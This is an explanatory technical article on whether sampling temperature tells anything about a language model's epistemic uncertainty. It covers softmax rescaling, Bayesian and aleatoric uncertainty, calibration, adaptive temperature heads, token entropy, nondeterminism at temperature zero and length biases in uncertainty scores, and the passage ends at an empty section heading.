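# Does sampling temperature carry any information about a language model's epistemic uncertainty?

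## How a language model draws its words, and what it means for it to be uncertain

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects each word choice in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because of that chance, a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and told it to reply with just the number if it knew. Over ten independent trials, the model returned "2" or "3", although the correct answer is 1.

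The variation in the model's answers comes from a random number generator, and whoever runs the model can reduce it by lowering the temperature. At temperature zero, the model would in principle repeat one of its answers all ten times, but it would be no better at counting letters. So although a person who said 2 and then 3 would plainly not know the answer, it isn't obvious that the model's randomness, or the temperature setting that governs it, carries any information about gaps in the model's knowledge. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and the term covers more than one thing.

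The DEEPSEEK case is not isolated. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes experiments in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked free versions of ChatGPT, in 2024 and again in 2025, whether research had supported each one. They asked each question ten times in identical words. For several hypotheses, ChatGPT answered true five times and false five times.

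### From scores to words

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek's own name reaches the model as something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which helps to explain why it counts the letters badly. At every step the network takes in all the tokens so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

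$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add to 1. Setting $T = 1$ leaves the logits unchanged. A higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even, and a lower $T$ concentrates them on the tokens with the highest logits.

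Suppose the logits for the DEEPSEEK question are 3 for the token "2", 2.5 for "3" and 1 for "1" (these values are invented), and every other token has negligible probability. At $T = 1$ the three probabilities are about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.57 the model writes "2", if it is between 0.57 and 0.92 the model writes "3", and if it is higher the model writes "1". The correct answer, "1", has about a 45% chance of never appearing in ten runs. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, here "2". It is the limit of the softmax draw as $T$ approaches zero.

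For a longer answer, the model appends the token it has just drawn and computes fresh logits. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, write as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x).$$

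Many different strings of tokens can express the same answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare, where "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the strings that mean the same thing gives the answer distribution, which is how likely the model is to give each distinct answer. Nobody can list all those strings, so researchers estimate the distribution by asking the model the question several times and counting how often it gives each answer.

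The meaning of the probabilities depends on how the model was trained. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. In a base model, 0.57 is an estimate of how often that token follows that kind of passage. Post-training then adjusts the same network to follow instructions, please human raters or earn rewards on tasks. The softmax step works the same way, but 0.57 is now a result of training for those goals and doesn't necessarily estimate how often anything occurs. Nearly all the chatbots people use are post-trained.

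### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Kalai and colleagues give a second example that is a cleaner case of missing knowledge. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, again only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. No pattern determines a person's birthday, so a model that did not see the date in training cannot work it out. This uncertainty is epistemic (from the Greek for knowledge) because it comes from a lack of information, and more information would remove it.

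Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains even with full knowledge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a model predicting a fair coin flip. The correct forecast stays at 50%, however much data the model gets. The same thing happens in language whenever a question has several good answers. A model with perfect knowledge of French geography can still answer "name a city in France" in dozens of ways.

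Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. They point out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty would count as epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) make a similar point about chatbots in *Position*. The uncertainty created by an ambiguous question looks irreducible until the chatbot can ask the user what they meant.

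The DEEPSEEK answers show that an error can be hard to classify as epistemic or aleatoric. The word was in the prompt, so no fact was missing. Kalai and colleagues blame a poor model, noting that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Kirchhof and colleagues describe one school that calls this kind of error aleatoric, because no amount of data would remove it while the type of model stays fixed, and another that calls it epistemic, because a better type of model would remove it. The second view seems more useful to someone who just wants to know whether to trust the "2".

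### Two meanings of "epistemic"

Researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" in both a strict and a loose sense, and switching between them causes much confusion about temperature.

The strict sense is Bayesian. Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a network, the numbers that training adjusts, and $D$ for the training data. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one $\theta$. It keeps a probability distribution $p(\theta \mid D)$ over all the values that the data leave plausible, and predicts by averaging over them:

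$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey, labels the first factor aleatoric and the second epistemic. More data narrows the second. To put a size on each part, researchers use entropy, $H = -\sum p \ln p$, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two terms:

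$$H[p(y \mid x, D)] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[p(y \mid x, \theta)] + I(y; \theta \mid x, D).$$

The first term on the right is the spread of each network's predictions, averaged over the plausible networks. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the predictions differ from one network to another.

Suppose that two networks with different values of $\theta$ fit the data equally well, and that a question has two possible answers. If both networks give each answer probability 0.5, their average prediction does too, and its entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). All of that entropy is aleatoric, because the networks agree. If instead one network is certain of the first answer and the other is certain of the second, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is epistemic, because the networks disagree.

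Researchers disagree even about the strict sense of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues use much the same example to show that those who define it as disagreement between models would say it is at its maximum in the second case, while those who go by the number of models still possible would say it is near its minimum, since only two are left. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that the mutual information only estimates the quantity people want, which is the entropy that further data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly off.

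*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the loose sense of epistemic uncertainty, which involves no integral and concerns whether a model has enough knowledge to answer a given question. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) adds the expectation that a model's output distribution tends to be more uniform when the model does not know the answer. Methods that infer ignorance from varied answers depend on this empirical claim, which may hold for some models and questions but not others.

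### What one network can show

Ordinary training yields a single set of parameters, not a distribution over them, as the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains for neural networks in general. If all ten answers to the DEEPSEEK question came from one network, they came from one $\theta$. Asking a million times would give a more precise estimate of that network's answer distribution, but it wouldn't show how a second network, trained on the same text from a different random start, would have answered. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) calls the uncertainty of any such predictor "purely aleatoric" because the predictor uses only one hypothesis.

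That verdict concerns the strict sense only. A network that never met Kalai's birthday can do no better, under training that penalises confident misses, than to spread its probability over many dates. The spread then sits inside its one predictive distribution, where sampling can reach it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, make this exact for a model whose probabilities match observed frequencies. Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next token and $q_X$ the model's prediction. Averaged over contexts,

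$$\mathbb{E}_X H(q_X) = H(Y \mid X) + I(Y; X \mid q_X).$$

The first term on the right is the spread that would remain even with a perfect predictor. The second is information about the next token that the text contains but the model misses. Their extreme case is a model that ignores the text and always predicts the overall frequency of each token. Its probabilities match the frequencies perfectly, but it misses all the information the text contains about the next token.

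So the entropy of a single model does include what the model is missing, on average, but added to the aleatoric part. The distribution for one question isn't enough to separate the two. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) describes the same problem in classifiers, where high entropy can mean that the classes overlap or that the input lies far from anything in the training data.

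Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in the strict sense takes more than one network. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) finds no tractable way to estimate the mutual information itself for models of this size. A rougher substitute is to train a few networks separately and compare them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with model families such as Pythia, which exist in several versions that differ only in their random seed. Disagreement between the versions captured part of the missing knowledge but could not reveal errors common to all of them. Shared training also reduces the disagreement quickly. The study's fitted curve predicts that small models whose training runs split at the halfway point show about 63% less disagreement than fully separate runs, and ten answers from one network share all of their training.

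### Calibration and discrimination

A measure of a model's uncertainty can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the weather-forecasting example that Kalai and colleagues use, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Discrimination depends only on ranking, that is, whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) explains that an AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is uninformative.

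Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions and gets half of them right. If it has 50% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are right. Its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. If it instead has 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is very poorly calibrated, because none of the answers it gives at 98% are right.

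Changing the 99 and 98 to 90 and 10 would leave the AUROC unchanged but bring the confidence much closer to the truth. A score can therefore rank answers well even when it can't be read as a probability. Lamb and colleagues complain that research comparing the meanings of sampled answers has mostly reported discrimination and neglected calibration.

### The setting, the distribution and the variation

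Three different things go by the name of a model's randomness, and the title question has to be put to each of them separately.

A user or developer usually sets the temperature to a fixed number before the model receives a question. That number is then the same whether the question is about Einstein's birthday, a much-repeated fact that large models seldom get wrong, or about Kalai's.

The network produces the logits that the temperature rescales. These logits depend on the parameters and the prompt, so they can differ between the Einstein and Kalai prompts. Companies do not always let users read them directly. OpenAI did not expose GPT-4's output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so the researchers had to work from the sampled text alone.

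Anyone can observe the variation among repeated answers, including the wrong and arbitrary answers that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. The repeated answers are a finite sample from the network's distribution after the temperature has rescaled it, so their variation depends on the network's distribution, the temperature and chance.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports a taxonomy that similarly divides uncertainty into input, parameter, token and decoding levels. Logits belong to the token level, temperature to the decoding level, and epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense to the parameter level.

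Someone who sees only the answers can't tell how much of their spread comes from the logits and how much from the temperature. Logits of 3, 2.5 and 1 at $T = 1$ give the same probabilities as logits of 6, 5 and 2 at $T = 2$. The second network's raw scores favour "2" over "3" by twice as much, but ten answers from it would look like ten answers from the first.

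## What the temperature setting does to the model's probabilities

A user or developer usually sets the temperature before the model receives a question, so it is the same whether or not the model knows the answer. The setting itself therefore carries no information about what the model knows.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions, and a developer runs all of them at $T = 0.7$. The chance that the model knows the answer to a randomly chosen question is 60%, and learning the temperature doesn't change that, because it was the same for every question. In information theory, the mutual information between a constant and any other variable is zero.

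Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *The End of Manual Decoding* that DeepSeek recommends different temperatures for different uses of its models. If a company runs factual questions at 0.3 and stories at 1.2, you can infer from a setting of 0.3 that the question is factual, and perhaps a little about whether the model can answer it. But that information comes from whoever sorted the questions. Wang and colleagues also used the test answers to search for the best fixed settings, so the settings they found do reflect how the model performs. For one model with 8 billion parameters, they arrived at temperatures of 0.8 on a mathematics contest and 0.3 on a set of hard science questions.

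Temperature can also predict answer quality. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of a reference model. The model's win rate was 25.68% at a temperature of 0.7 and 8.60% at 1.5. The extra randomness made the responses worse, but the model had the same parameters at both settings, and so the same knowledge.

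### Temperatures chosen by the model

The argument fails for a model that sets its own temperature. Wang and colleagues built such a system, AutoDeco. At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and turns it into logits. AutoDeco adds two small networks, called heads, which use the same hidden state to set a temperature and a cut-off for unlikely tokens. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained only the heads, using the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. The training favoured settings that made the next token of the solution most probable.

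This links the temperature to the model's uncertainty. When the model's top token is correct, the best temperature is close to zero, because lowering the temperature raises that token's probability. When the top token is often wrong, a higher temperature works better. Easy tokens are so common that the researchers ignored a large share of them in training (60%, for instance) to keep the head from being too conservative.

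A temperature from AutoDeco can carry information about whether the next token is likely to be right, but it can also reflect how much diversity the prompt requests. After some further training, the researchers added a request for low diversity to 100 prompts, and the average temperature fell from 0.72 to 0.61. A request for high diversity raised it to 0.82, though neither request changed what the model knew. Kong and Lin's system depends even more on style. It infers the kind of conversation from the hidden state and picks a temperature between values that they chose by hand, from 0.30 for rigorous prompts to 1.50 for playful ones, so an easy sum inside a joke could get a higher temperature than an unanswerable question in a formal letter.

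Adaptive temperature scaling comes closer to measuring knowledge, because its purpose is to correct the model's confidence. In the version that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, introduced, a head takes the network's last hidden state and outputs one temperature for each token. Dividing all the logits at a step by the same number leaves their order alone, so the top token stays on top and only its probability changes. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, depends on whether the top token was right:

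$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\ln p_y & \text{if the top token is the correct token } y,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{i} \ln p_i & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two cases. The loss rewards a higher probability for the correct token when the model is right, and an even spread over the whole vocabulary when it is wrong. Xie and colleagues warn that the usual loss, which always rewards the correct token, can make a model more confident where it is wrong. This can happen when the correct token ranks second and sharpening takes probability from the many tokens below it.

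A short calculation shows why the resulting number can carry information. Take all the steps that the head can't distinguish from one another, and suppose that they share the same logits and that the model's top token is right in a fraction $r$ of them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average loss is smallest at the temperature where

$$\mathbb{E}_T[z] = r\,z_{\text{top}} + (1-r)\,\bar z.$$

The left side is the average logit under the rescaled probabilities, $z_{\text{top}}$ is the highest logit, and $\bar z$ is the unweighted average logit over the vocabulary. A larger $r$ requires a higher average logit and so a lower temperature. If the vocabulary is large and every token except the top one has the same logit, the top token's probability is almost exactly $r$.

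Even this temperature measures only how much correction the logits need, so getting a confidence score requires both the temperature and the logits. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and all but the top one have equal logits. If the top token leads by 10 and is right half the time, the formula gives a temperature of about 0.87. If it leads by 20 and is right 90% of the time, the temperature is about 1.46. The more reliable token gets the higher temperature because its logits are more exaggerated.

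It is unclear how well a head can learn this. Lamb and colleagues argue that adaptive scaling overfits to filler tokens, which make up much of a text and carry little information about the answer, and they got better results from a single fitted temperature. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) tried per-token temperatures for a different purpose, to make a small model's predictions match a larger model's. Choosing each token's best temperature in hindsight gave a large gain, but heads that predicted the temperature from hidden states failed to capture that gain.

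When such a head works, its information comes from the hidden state. The software could display the head's output next to the answer and keep sampling at $T = 1$, and the user would learn just as much.

### Rescaling can be undone

The fixed setting still changes the probabilities, so it might seem to add or destroy information in them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write its effect without mentioning logits at all. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at $T = 1$, then

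$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Raising these new probabilities to the power $T$ and rescaling the results to add to 1 gives back the originals. In the invented DEEPSEEK example, the probabilities of "2", "3" and "1" were 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. At $T = 2$ they become 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. Squaring these and rescaling returns 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, apart from rounding.

Applying a known, finite temperature above zero preserves all the information in the full distribution. If some formula could detect ignorance from the probabilities at $T = 0.3$, another could detect it equally well from those at $T = 1$. Information is lost only at the limits. At $T = 0$, the distribution shows only which token was most probable, and as $T$ grows without bound, every token's probability approaches $1/|V|$.

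Undoing the rescaling requires knowing the temperature, and suitable temperatures can give very different distributions the same entropy. Mattei and Loureiro give two distributions over three options, one confident (0.01, 0.09 and 0.9) and one undecided (0.4, 0.35 and 0.25). Their entropies are about 0.36 and 1.08 nats. Heating the confident one to $T \approx 2.7$ and cooling the undecided one to $T \approx 0.25$ gives both an entropy of 0.9. Mattei and Loureiro also show that, when a distribution has a single most probable option, rescaling gives the distribution closest to the original among all those with the required entropy, so choosing a temperature amounts to choosing an entropy for the output. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions.

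Sampled answers are different, because a few draws show only part of the distribution. In the DEEPSEEK example, the 45% chance that the correct answer never appears in ten draws rises to about 88% at $T = 0.5$ and falls to about 15% at $T = 2$. But if the temperature is too high, every token turns up about equally often, and the draws give little information about which one has the highest logit. When only two tokens matter, a draw gives the most information about the gap between their logits at a temperature of roughly that gap divided by 2.4. For a gap of 5, that temperature is about 2.1, and each draw gives about 2.6 times as much information as a draw at $T = 1$. Adjusting the temperature this way only helps to measure the network's distribution, which may or may not reflect its epistemic uncertainty.

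### How entropy responds to heating

Raising the temperature always raises the entropy of the next-token distribution, unless all the logits are equal. The rate follows from a few lines of calculus. Write $Z = \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$ for the sum in the softmax and $\mu = \sum_i p_i z_i$ for the average logit at temperature $T$. Since $\ln p_i = z_i/T - \ln Z$, the entropy is

$$H = \ln Z - \frac{\mu}{T}.$$

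Differentiating $\ln Z$ gives $-\mu/T^2$. Differentiating $\mu/T$ gives $\mu'/T - \mu/T^2$, where $\mu'$ is the rate at which the average logit changes with temperature. The terms in $\mu$ cancel and leave $dH/dT = -\mu'/T$. Each probability changes at the rate $p_i(\mu - z_i)/T^2$, so $\mu' = -\mathrm{Var}(z)/T^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}.$$

The variance weights each logit by its token's probability at temperature $T$. Mattei and Loureiro prove an equivalent formula in terms of $1/T$. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves the version in terms of $T$ for the attention weights inside a network, which use the same softmax.

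The formula makes it possible to learn something about a distribution from how its entropy changes with temperature. If one distribution gives a token probability 0.9 and divides the rest equally among 40 others, while a second gives two tokens 0.5 each, both have an entropy of about 0.69 nats at $T = 1$. Raising the temperature to $T = 1.1$ increases the first distribution's entropy to about 1.03 nats and leaves the second's unchanged. At $T = 1$ the variance of the logits equals the varentropy, the variance of $-\ln p$, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends for distinguishing distributions with the same entropy. Varentropy can be computed from the probabilities at $T = 1$ without changing the temperature.

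Entropy's response to temperature is harder to connect to ignorance. An exact tie between options has zero varentropy. If a model gave all 365 days of the year equal probability when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, it would plainly lack the fact, but moderate heating would barely change its entropy. *LogitScope* (2026), a framework for analysing token probabilities, interprets high varentropy combined with high entropy as a sign that a model is split between distinct options, but this test would miss an exact tie.

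Changing the temperature can also reverse a comparison between two prompts, because it affects their distributions differently. Suppose that for prompt A one token has probability 0.7 and 300 others have 0.001 each, and that for prompt B two tokens have 0.5 each.

| | Entropy at $T = 1$ | Entropy at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.32 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Prompt B | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |

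The model looks much less certain about A than about B at $T = 1$, but much less certain about B than about A at $T = 0.5$. The order reverses just below $T = 0.8$. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which makes each of A's 300 small probabilities negligible compared with the one that started at 0.49, while B's two tokens stay equally likely.

This is consistent with rescaling being reversible. The full distributions contain the same information at both temperatures, but entropy reduces each to one number, and the temperature determines how much the unlikely tokens contribute to it. Neither temperature gives the right order in general. A's 300 unlikely tokens could be wrong dates or harmless ways to begin a sentence, and B's two tokens could start rival answers or two wordings of the same one.

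*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's interface and the inference software vLLM typically return probabilities at $T = 1$, whatever temperature was used to sample the tokens. A researcher who computes entropy from these probabilities may therefore avoid the setting's direct effect without noticing. The setting still has an indirect effect, because each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next logits. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured entropy at $T = 1$ for reasoning sampled at various temperatures. On easy and medium questions, entropy rose much faster with temperature in incorrect attempts than in correct ones. On hard questions, correct attempts didn't reliably have low entropy. Even the result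 for easier questions is ambiguous, since an unlucky draw at a high temperature can cause both the error and the unusual text that follows it.

### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

Everything so far concerns a single token. One might expect that sampling each token at $T = 0.5$ would square the probability of every complete answer and then rescale the results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception. When software chooses the next token $x$ at temperature $T$, its weight is

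$$\Big(\sum_{\text{endings}} p(x, \text{ending})\Big)^{1/T}, \quad\text{whereas tempering whole texts gives it}\quad \sum_{\text{endings}} p(x, \text{ending})^{1/T}.$$

In the ordinary method, the software adds up the probabilities of all the ways the text could continue after each token, then raises that sum to a power. A token with many improbable endings can therefore get a higher probability than a token with one probable ending.

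Suppose that a model, asked for someone's birthday, has a 40% chance of starting with "I", which always leads to "I don't know", and a 60% chance of starting with "On", followed by any of 100 equally likely dates. "I don't know" is the most probable complete answer, at 0.4 compared with 0.006 for each date. At $T = 0.5$, token-by-token sampling squares the probabilities of the first token and rescales them to sum to 1, so the chance of "I" falls to $0.16/(0.16 + 0.36)$, or about 31%. Greedy decoding always produces a date. If the software instead squared and rescaled the probabilities of complete answers, "I don't know" would come up about 98% of the time.

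In this example, cooling makes the answers more varied. The entropy over complete answers rises from 3.44 nats at $T = 1$ to 3.81 at $T = 0.5$, because the model more often takes the branch with 100 endings. Tempering whole answers would lower the entropy to 0.21. Mattei and Loureiro found the same kind of reversal in a toy model with two-token texts, and they warn that temperature isn't a reliable way to control the diversity of a model's output.

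This also limits what an observer can recover from sampled answers. Reversing the temperature correctly requires the probabilities at each step, not just the frequency of each answer. For example, taking the square roots of the answer frequencies at $T = 0.5$ and rescaling them gives about 6% for "I don't know", far from the true 40%.

Tempering whole texts directly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating part of an answer and accepting or rejecting the change according to how probable the two versions are. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that tempering whole texts differs from tempering one token at a time by a factor for each token, which depends on how probable that token's continuations are. The two methods agree at the last token because nothing follows it.

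### What top-k and top-p cut-offs discard

Many systems combine temperature with a cut-off. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two common ones. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than $p$. Both then rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens to add up to 1 and draw from those tokens.

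Unlike temperature, a cut-off destroys information. It preserves the ratios between the surviving tokens' probabilities, but nobody can recover the removed tokens or their probabilities from the new distribution. With $k = 50$, prompt A keeps its main token and 49 of the 300 unlikely ones. Its entropy at $T = 1$ falls from 2.32 nats to about 0.50, below prompt B's 0.69, so the cut-off alone reverses which prompt has the higher entropy.

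At most steps, little probability is lost. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. But a cut-off at a fixed number of tokens removes the most probability when the distribution is flattest, as it is when a model has spread its probability over hundreds of dates.

### Why answers can vary at temperature 0

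Repeated answers to the same prompt often differ at $T = 0$, although in principle they should be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions inside the network. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. When the Thinking Machines researchers replaced these operations with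 versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Such small differences matter only when the two highest logits are nearly equal. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token differed at 62 of 32,640 steps. At all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, so the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up.

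Variation at temperature 0 thus exposes near-ties, and a near-tie needn't involve missing knowledge. The 1,000 Feynman texts agreed for 102 tokens, up to his place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the split was over wording. Once two texts differ in one token, the model computes all its later logits from different contexts, and further differences accumulate. The 80 texts are therefore not evidence of 80 separate points of uncertainty. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds this accumulation especially pronounced in models that write out long reasoning, where an early rounding difference can affect accuracy.

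A model's ignorance can also go unnoticed at temperature 0. In the invented DEEPSEEK example, the top two logits are 0.5 apart, more than ten times the gap at any of those 62 changes. A model with those logits would almost certainly give the same wrong answer, "2", every time.

The amount of variation depends heavily on the number format. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty stored numbers in bfloat16, a coarse 16-bit format, the top token changed at 320 of 32,640 steps, but with 32-bit numbers it never changed. They also trained small models to widen the gap between the top two logits, whether or not the top one was correct. On a set of school mathematics problems, this training cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

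## Entropy of the next word

Anyone who can read a network's next-token probabilities can measure their spread from a single answer, without asking the question again. The usual measure is token entropy, the entropy of the distribution at one position $t$ in the text:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_{t,i} \ln p_{t,i}.$$

It doesn't depend on which token the software goes on to draw.

Suppose someone asks a model who founded Lego and when, and the model answers "Christiansen founded it in 1932." The table gives invented probabilities at $T = 1$, with at most two options at each position.

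| Token | Probability | Alternative | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ | 0.90 | Lego | 0.33 |
| iansen | 0.99 | ensen | 0.06 |
| founded | 0.50 | established | 0.69 |
| it | 1.00 | none | 0 |
| in | 1.00 | none | 0 |
| 1932 | 0.50 | 1934 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.70 | , | 0.61 |

The sequence log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the seven probabilities. Here it is −1.86, so the probability of the whole answer is about 0.16. Length normalisation divides the sum by the number of tokens, giving −0.27, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.77 per token. Perplexity, another common score, is the reciprocal of that mean, or 1.30. The mean token entropy is 0.34 nats.

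### Synonyms and dates

The entropy before "founded" is the same as the entropy before "1932". No information about Lego would remove the choice between "founded" and "established", since both are correct, but learning the date would remove the choice of year. Changing the temperature can't separate the two cases, because an even split stays even at every temperature.

The scores for the whole answer can't separate uncertainty about the date from uncertainty about the wording either. If the model gave 1932 a probability of 1, the probability of the answer would double to 0.31 and the mean entropy would fall to 0.24 nats. Both scores would change to the same values if the model always wrote "founded" but still split its probability between dates.

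The first token of a name largely determines the rest, so the later tokens usually add little entropy, even when the name is wrong. A model that guessed at the founder's name would have high entropy at the first token and very low entropy after it, so low entropy in the later tokens is not evidence that the name is right.

The full stop in the example has an entropy of 0.61 nats because the model might have gone on to say where Christiansen founded the company. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) includes a real case, in which GPT-4o mini had to complete the words "My least favorite TV show". The model assigned 49.25% to "is" and 49.25% to "My", presumably to restart the sentence. Most of this entropy seems to be about whether to repeat the user's words, although OpenAI attributes the low confidence to the difficulty of guessing the user's tastes.

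In the Lego answer, the entropies add up to 2.38 nats, of which 0.69 come from the date. The average of this sum over many answers sampled at $T = 1$ equals the entropy over all the strings the model could write. Farquhar and colleagues call this naive entropy, and in their tests it was worse at detecting errors than entropy over meanings.

### Why longer answers look less certain

If the model had answered just "1932", the probability of its answer would have been 0.5 instead of 0.16, although its uncertainty about the date would have been the same. Every extra token multiplies the probability by at most 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003. A long text is improbable mainly because there are so many other ways to write it.

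Length normalisation reverses the comparison. The one-word answer now scores 0.5 per token and the sentence 0.77, so the sentence looks more certain. Dividing by length assumes that uncertainty grows in proportion to length, but uncertainty about a fact is often concentrated in one or two tokens, and the predictable words around them dilute it. The normalised score is also no longer the probability that the model would produce the answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out.

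*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found both biases in Llama 3.1 8B on translation, school mathematics and summarisation, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. Longer outputs looked less certain by sequence probability, but more certain by perplexity and mean token entropy. Translation quality had almost no relationship with length, so both trends were misleading for translation. The paper's correction is to fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, and keep only the part of the score that the line doesn't explain.

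Length carries information in mathematics, so removing its effect isn't always right. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and Vashurin and colleagues found that accuracy fell with length. For such tasks they add the accuracy trend back, which requires some graded answers. *TokUR* (2025) reports that on three sets of mathematics problems, length normalisation made log-likelihood worse at detecting wrong solutions. Preferring shorter solutions, without using any probabilities, performed competitively.

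Length can also make an uncertainty score look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods on question answering and graded the answers in seven ways. Some common grading methods count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and some of these mark down long answers even when they are correct. Under such grading, answer length alone was a competitive measure of uncertainty. Grading by another language model agreed better with human annotators, and under that grading length ranked last. Some of the earlier success of sequence probability may therefore have come from a length bias it shared with the grading.

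### Reading the probabilities in practice

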